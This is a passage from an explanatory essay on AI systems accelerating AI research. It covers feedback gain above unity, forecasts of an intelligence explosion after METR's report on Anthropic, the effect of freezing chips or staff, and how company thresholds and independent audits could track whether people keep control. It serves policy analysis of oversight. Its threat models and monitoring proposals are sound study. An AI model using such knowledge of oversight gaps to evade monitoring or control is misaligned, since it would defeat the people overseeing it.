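That alone wouldn't rule out very fast progress. Forethought estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress would be a thousandfold increase. Four generations could achieve that increase in one year if each had 5.6 times the effective compute of the last. To fit ten years of progress into one year, each would need about 320 times as much as the last.

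Long training runs would therefore make fast progress arrive in larger steps. A 320-fold step equals two and a half years of progress at the recent rate. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity, but people would have to adapt to a much more capable model without having used any model in between. Ord warns that larger steps between models would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

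Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might get around the delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient training to reach a given capability sooner. They add that nobody knows how far either method can go. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI agent might rewrite the software that connects its model to tools and use the new version within seconds. But Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

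Using more efficient algorithms to shorten the main training run leaves less of the gain for improving the model. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same three months or an equally good one in six weeks.

Another variant of Forethought's simulation accounts for the time needed to retrain models from scratch. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of efficiency. By Forethought's rough figures, software efficiency would have to double six times, instead of five, before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining therefore slows the acceleration only slightly, and the chances of making three or ten years of progress in one year hardly change.

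But this variant sets no minimum length for a training run. If progress became 32 times as fast, a three-month run would have to shrink to less than three days. If runs couldn't get shorter than two weeks, further acceleration would have to come from larger improvements between one model and the next, or from methods that don't need a new model.

### Spurts and long rises

A period above unity also ends if AI runs out of things it can improve. In the earlier example of a growth spurt, AI improved only one of the two processes that training needs. Cunningham and colleagues describe that case with a formula for overall efficiency, A:

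1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI improves only the second, 1/A₂ shrinks towards zero but 1/A₁ stays fixed, so overall efficiency can't rise above A₁. If the first process initially takes a tenth of the computation, overall efficiency can improve at most tenfold.

The acceleration ends well before this ceiling, because the savings keep shrinking. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the gain would be 1.5 if AI could improve both processes equally. The formula then implies that overall efficiency accelerates only while the second process takes more than six-sevenths of the computation.

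| Initial share of computation that AI can't reduce | Rise in efficiency before acceleration ends | Greatest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2-fold |
| 10% | 1.4-fold | 10-fold |
| 1% | 14-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | 140-fold | 1,000-fold |

Once the gain passes one, efficiency could rise 1.4-fold or 140-fold. If efficiency normally triples every year, a 1.4-fold rise is about four months' worth of progress, a brief spurt that a company might hardly notice. A 140-fold rise is about four and a half years' worth, and could change what AI can do before the rise ended.

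A speed-up can also end quickly when there is little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If today's kernels are 50 per cent efficient, perfect ones would only be twice as efficient. If the early gains come mostly from work like this, which can be checked quickly, the first period above unity is likely to be short.

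However, one spurt can lead to another, because by the time AI has exhausted the gains from one process, it may be good enough to work on the next. Burtsev likewise expects several separate periods above unity. A slowdown after the first spurt would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration was over.

Compute could end even a long rise. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

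C = min(A, T) × T

T is the compute used for training, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 has no effect until the company has more compute, because the new algorithms work only in larger training runs. AI might therefore discover better algorithms that no existing data centre is big enough to use.

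The real limit is probably less strict, since Patel and Han found large gains within a small, fixed compute budget. But if the best algorithms do need larger training runs, a software-only loop would eventually have to wait for new data centres, which can be delayed for reasons unrelated to technology. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

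### Forecasts after METR's report

In November 2026, forecasters disagreed about how long the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic would last. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimated that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, with more capable AI helping them improve AI even faster, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

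Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

Ege Erdil, who led the estimates of r for several kinds of software, expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in the debate, put the same chance above 50 per cent and expected superintelligence in 2027.

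Part of the disagreement may be about what ends an acceleration. According to Forethought, Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought's own simulation suggests it would probably continue through several powers of ten of improvement. Someone could therefore accept that the loop will pass unity gain and still expect only a short burst of progress.

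The forecasts are also closer than their dates suggest. Cotra's is conditional on the acceleration compounding, whereas Erdil gives a particular outcome a 20 per cent chance, which is high for such an extreme event within about two years. Patel writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities weren't very different and that society needs a plan either way.

Whether the acceleration compounds matters a great deal. Suppose a company now progresses at twice its old pace, and the pace will double again after another two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If every later doubling also takes two years' worth, progress becomes infinite in about 17 months. If the doublings take 2, 4, 8 and then 16 years' worth, the pace doubles only about every nine months. But over the next twelve months, the first case brings 3.4 years' worth of progress and the second brings 3.2, a difference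 too small to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

Ord similarly concludes that measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out growth to infinity without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. They can still be evidence for or against it, especially if they show how the returns to research and the generation time are changing.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The doubled pace counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But it doesn't test a view he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace. He concludes that acceleration after full automation "could still go either way".

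The doubled pace shows that AI can already speed up research considerably. We can't learn much from it about the limits that would end a period of gain above unity, because Anthropic may not have reached those limits yet.

### When institutions set the pace

Even very fast progress inside AI companies may not change the rest of the world as quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

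On this view, AI's capability could jump suddenly without society changing as fast. If AI learned to diagnose a rare disease overnight, hospitals would still have to test it, buy it, train their staff and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. Such delays would fit the survey mentioned earlier, in which most executives had seen no effect of AI on their firms.

However, slow institutions also delay protection. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laws, regulators and democratic procedures might fall behind if progress accelerates rapidly, and that the costs of adjusting to new technology may be higher the faster it arrives.

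The argument of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan is therefore strongest for effects that depend on many organisations changing how they work, such as higher productivity, and weaker for harm that a few people could cause on their own. A company or government with far better AI than its rivals might also gain power over them well before most organisations have learned to use the technology.

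## Can a gradual crossing still serve as a line for decisions?

People often draw lines across gradual changes. A driver's risk of crashing rises smoothly with each drink, with no jump at the legal alcohol limit. The limit still works because drunk driving is dangerous, a police officer can test for it at the roadside, and a driver can't escape the result by arguing about what "drunk" means.

A line for AI research would have to work the same way. A company or government would decide in advance what to do when the loop reached a certain point, such as tightening security, informing a regulator or pausing. Crossing the line would have to change which decision is right. Someone would have to recognise the crossing in time to act, and the companies with the most to lose shouldn't be able to deny it credibly. Unity gain matters a great deal for some decisions, but it is hard to recognise and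 easy to dispute.

### What a freeze on inputs would do

Governments can most easily control outside inputs to AI research, for example by restricting chip exports or refusing permits for data centres. If a government freezes a laboratory's staff and chips while the gain is below one, the growth rate starts to fall, because progress depended on adding more of them. If the gain is above one, the growth rate keeps rising for as long as the gain stays there.

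The table gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency after such a freeze. It uses the research equation, with φ at 0.5 and efficiency growing at 0.5 a year when the freeze begins.

| Gain | At the freeze | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

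A freeze works reasonably well at a gain of 0.5 and fails badly at 1.5. But at 0.9 and 1.1, its results are similar for years, and efficiency keeps growing at both. When deciding whether to freeze, how far the gain is from one therefore matters more than whether it is above or below one.

It also matters which loops the gain includes. In an earlier example, the software loop contributed 0.6, better chips 0.3 and more chips 0.2, for a total of 1.1. Freezing chips would break the two chip loops and leave a gain of only 0.6, so progress would slow even though the total had been above one. An official considering such a freeze therefore needs to know the software loop's gain on its own.

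Governments could still act once the gain exceeds unity. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres, and perhaps limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Restrictions on AI's research work would lower θ. If r is 1.5, reducing θ from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers the gain from 1.2 to 0.9.

The best case for using unity gain as a line is that each side calls for a different policy. Withholding inputs is enough to end the acceleration below unity gain, but above it someone has to restrict how companies use AI for research, which requires more intrusive powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except a favoured one, so it would be useful to know when withholding inputs was no longer enough.

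### Recognising the crossing in time

No test measures the gain of AI research as reliably as a breath test measures alcohol. The estimates of today's gain described earlier range from about 0.1 to almost 1.2, depending on the method and assumptions. Even if researchers reduced the error to 0.3 in either direction, an official who waited for the best estimate to reach 1 might not act until the true gain was 1.3.

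There is also more than one gain to measure. One company's gain could be 0.8 while another's is 1.1. In Burtsev's model, companies that are each below one can be above it together if they learn from each other, which a rule that tested each company separately would miss. Within a single company, the gain might be above one for work that a computer can check in seconds and below one for designing new kinds of models. It could also fall back after a short period of growth. A usable rule would have to specify whose gain counts, for which work and for how long.

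Faster progress can go unnoticed at first, even though it is much easier to observe than the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

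Outsiders have been surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Better tests may not solve the problem soon, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

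One option is to set a warning line well below unity, since a gradual crossing gives no reason to wait for a gain of exactly one. At a gain of 0.7, feedback would eventually make progress 3.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would, which already deserves attention. Even if that estimate were 0.3 too low, the true gain would be no higher than one. An early line would produce more false alarms, so it should trigger light measures such as extra reporting, while more burdensome ones wait for stronger evidence.

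### Who decides that the line has been crossed

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. In both cases, the company's judgement would matter more than the threshold.

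Anthropic's record partly supports this. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company's earlier policy required it to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

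Anthropic then put three more versions of the policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes.

A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that its February models posed very little risk from automated research, but objected that the argument didn't account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. A threshold based on acceleration addresses that objection. But a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company can revise it several times in one spring.

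Unity gain would be even easier to dispute, because the result depends on many uncertain inputs. In the earlier calculation, if AI has doubled research effort, the gain is 0.59 with the highest estimate of efficiency growth and 0.23 with the lowest in the table. A company that wanted to stay below a line at 0.5 could choose the lower estimate, and nobody could currently prove it wrong. To prevent this, the company would have to agree on the formula and data sources beforehand and let someone else do the calculation.

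### Anthropic's line at twice the old pace

In practice, companies have chosen lines that are easier to define. Zinner describes two ways of meeting the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, often called "dramatic acceleration", requires one year to bring as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

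Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

That last condition is close to a test of the gain, but it can't show whether the gain is above or below one. In the earlier example with growing outside inputs, the laboratory with a gain of 0.9 also keeps accelerating for years.

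The threshold was hard to apply even in hindsight. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup below a factor of two, but the private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true speedup exceeded two.

METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, far too small for any existing measurement to detect.

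On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded that it already had, because METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from current models.

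A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the later statement is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

A company can act earlier if it counts expected acceleration. A finished model reflects research from months before, so a company that waits for its scores will always be late. But expectations are harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

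Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for insider threats from both people and AIs. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

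This is a reasonable response to an early warning, especially as METR judged the risk from the July models to be low. It may also explain why Anthropic declared the threshold met before its released models had clearly crossed it. A company would probably argue much harder over whether it had crossed a line that required it to pause.

OpenAI has also used speed as a line. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the "critical" level for self-improvement required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could triple its pace without meeting the second criterion. At five times the 2024 pace, even three months of waiting for confirmation would allow fifteen months' worth of progress. The lower level, "high", would come much earlier, when AI helped every OpenAI researcher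 as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would.

### When speed and gain disagree

A company can pass a speed threshold while its gain is well below one. Suppose outside inputs grow steadily and the gain is 0.6. Feedback eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast, so the company passes twice its old pace while still accelerating. Because AI caused the speedup, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold. But if a government froze the company's inputs, its growth rate would start to fall.

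The gain can also exceed one without speeding up research much. In Burtsev's weakly supercritical scenario, it is above one for about five years, but research speeds up by less than 2 per cent. A company watching for a doubled pace would miss the crossing.

Progress can also speed up with almost no feedback. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in capability may be temporary if it came from unusually large amounts of training compute. Progress would then slow again as compute returned to its trend. Anthropic's requirement that AI plausibly cause much of the doubling should exclude such a case. But applying that requirement means estimating AI's share, and METR was much less certain about that than about the acceleration.

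Whether speed or gain makes the better line depends on the decision. A regulator who needs eighteen months to write a rule should use speed, because changes can outpace the rule even at a gain of 0.9. An official asking whether fewer chips would end the acceleration needs to know the gain.

### What companies could disclose

Current laws don't provide enough information to apply either line. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They propose standardised reports to governments and independent auditors, covering three subjects:

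| Subject | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely an intelligence explosion is | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes limit progress; spending on people, experiments and AI labour |
| Whether one has begun | AI's share of research contributions; growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Whether people keep control | How companies decide to use AI more widely in research; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; oversight arrangements; incidents |

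Companies already publish some of this voluntarily. For example, Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This increase doesn't translate directly into a gain. If research consisted of equally long tasks and none could replace another, automating 26 per cent of them would make research at most 1.35 times as fast.

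Cunningham and colleagues give a more detailed list of the data they want for calculating the gain. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. They also want the training compute of models released since 2024 and staff figures that separate researchers from engineers. These data would narrow the estimates of r, which now vary enough to put the same laboratory on either side of unity.

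Companies could get an early warning from spending figures in their existing accounts. With r at one and the older data that Cunningham and colleagues use on the value of better models, the more favourable estimate is that the gain reaches one when AI labour makes up about half of the research budget. On the less favourable estimate, the gain doesn't quite reach one even if AI labour makes up the whole budget. That range is wide, but a company where AI labour's share rose from 5 to 40 per cent in a year would have good reason to look more closely.

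The most direct way to learn about bottlenecks would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less, and surveying research managers would cost less still.

The survey could help show whether the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is above or below one, which Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't settle. Suppose managers think that twice the researchers would bring 20 per cent more progress, twice the compute 40 per cent more, and both together 80 per cent more. If the elasticity were one, the separate effects would multiply to give 68 per cent. The higher answer of 80 per cent implies an elasticity below one, so compute would increasingly limit what a growing supply of AI labour could add.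 An answer below 68 per cent would imply the opposite.

But a difference of twelve percentage points could easily come from bad guesses. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI had made their own work faster or slower, and managers would have to guess about a hypothetical laboratory.

The randomised trial described earlier, in which only half of the teams get a new model, would probably detect a crossing earliest, because its result could arrive before the model's successor does. Repeating the trial with each major model would show whether the gain was approaching one.

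Trends in capability would give a much later signal. In the earlier example with growing inputs, the difference between the laboratories with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 becomes obvious only after about five years. AI's share of merged code is no better a signal, because it is already above 80 per cent at Anthropic and has little room to rise.

Half of the teams would have to work without the company's best model during the trial, and a company in a close race might refuse. Spending figures and manager surveys would then be the best early evidence, with efficiency growth as a later check.

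Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the case Anthropic made in its February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for acceleration. Companies may also withhold such figures to avoid helping competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's later assessment.

Disclosure to an auditor would reduce that problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to assess AI systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside some companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor could see the trial results and spending figures in confidence, calculate the gain with a formula agreed in advance, and publish only the estimate and its margin of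 error.
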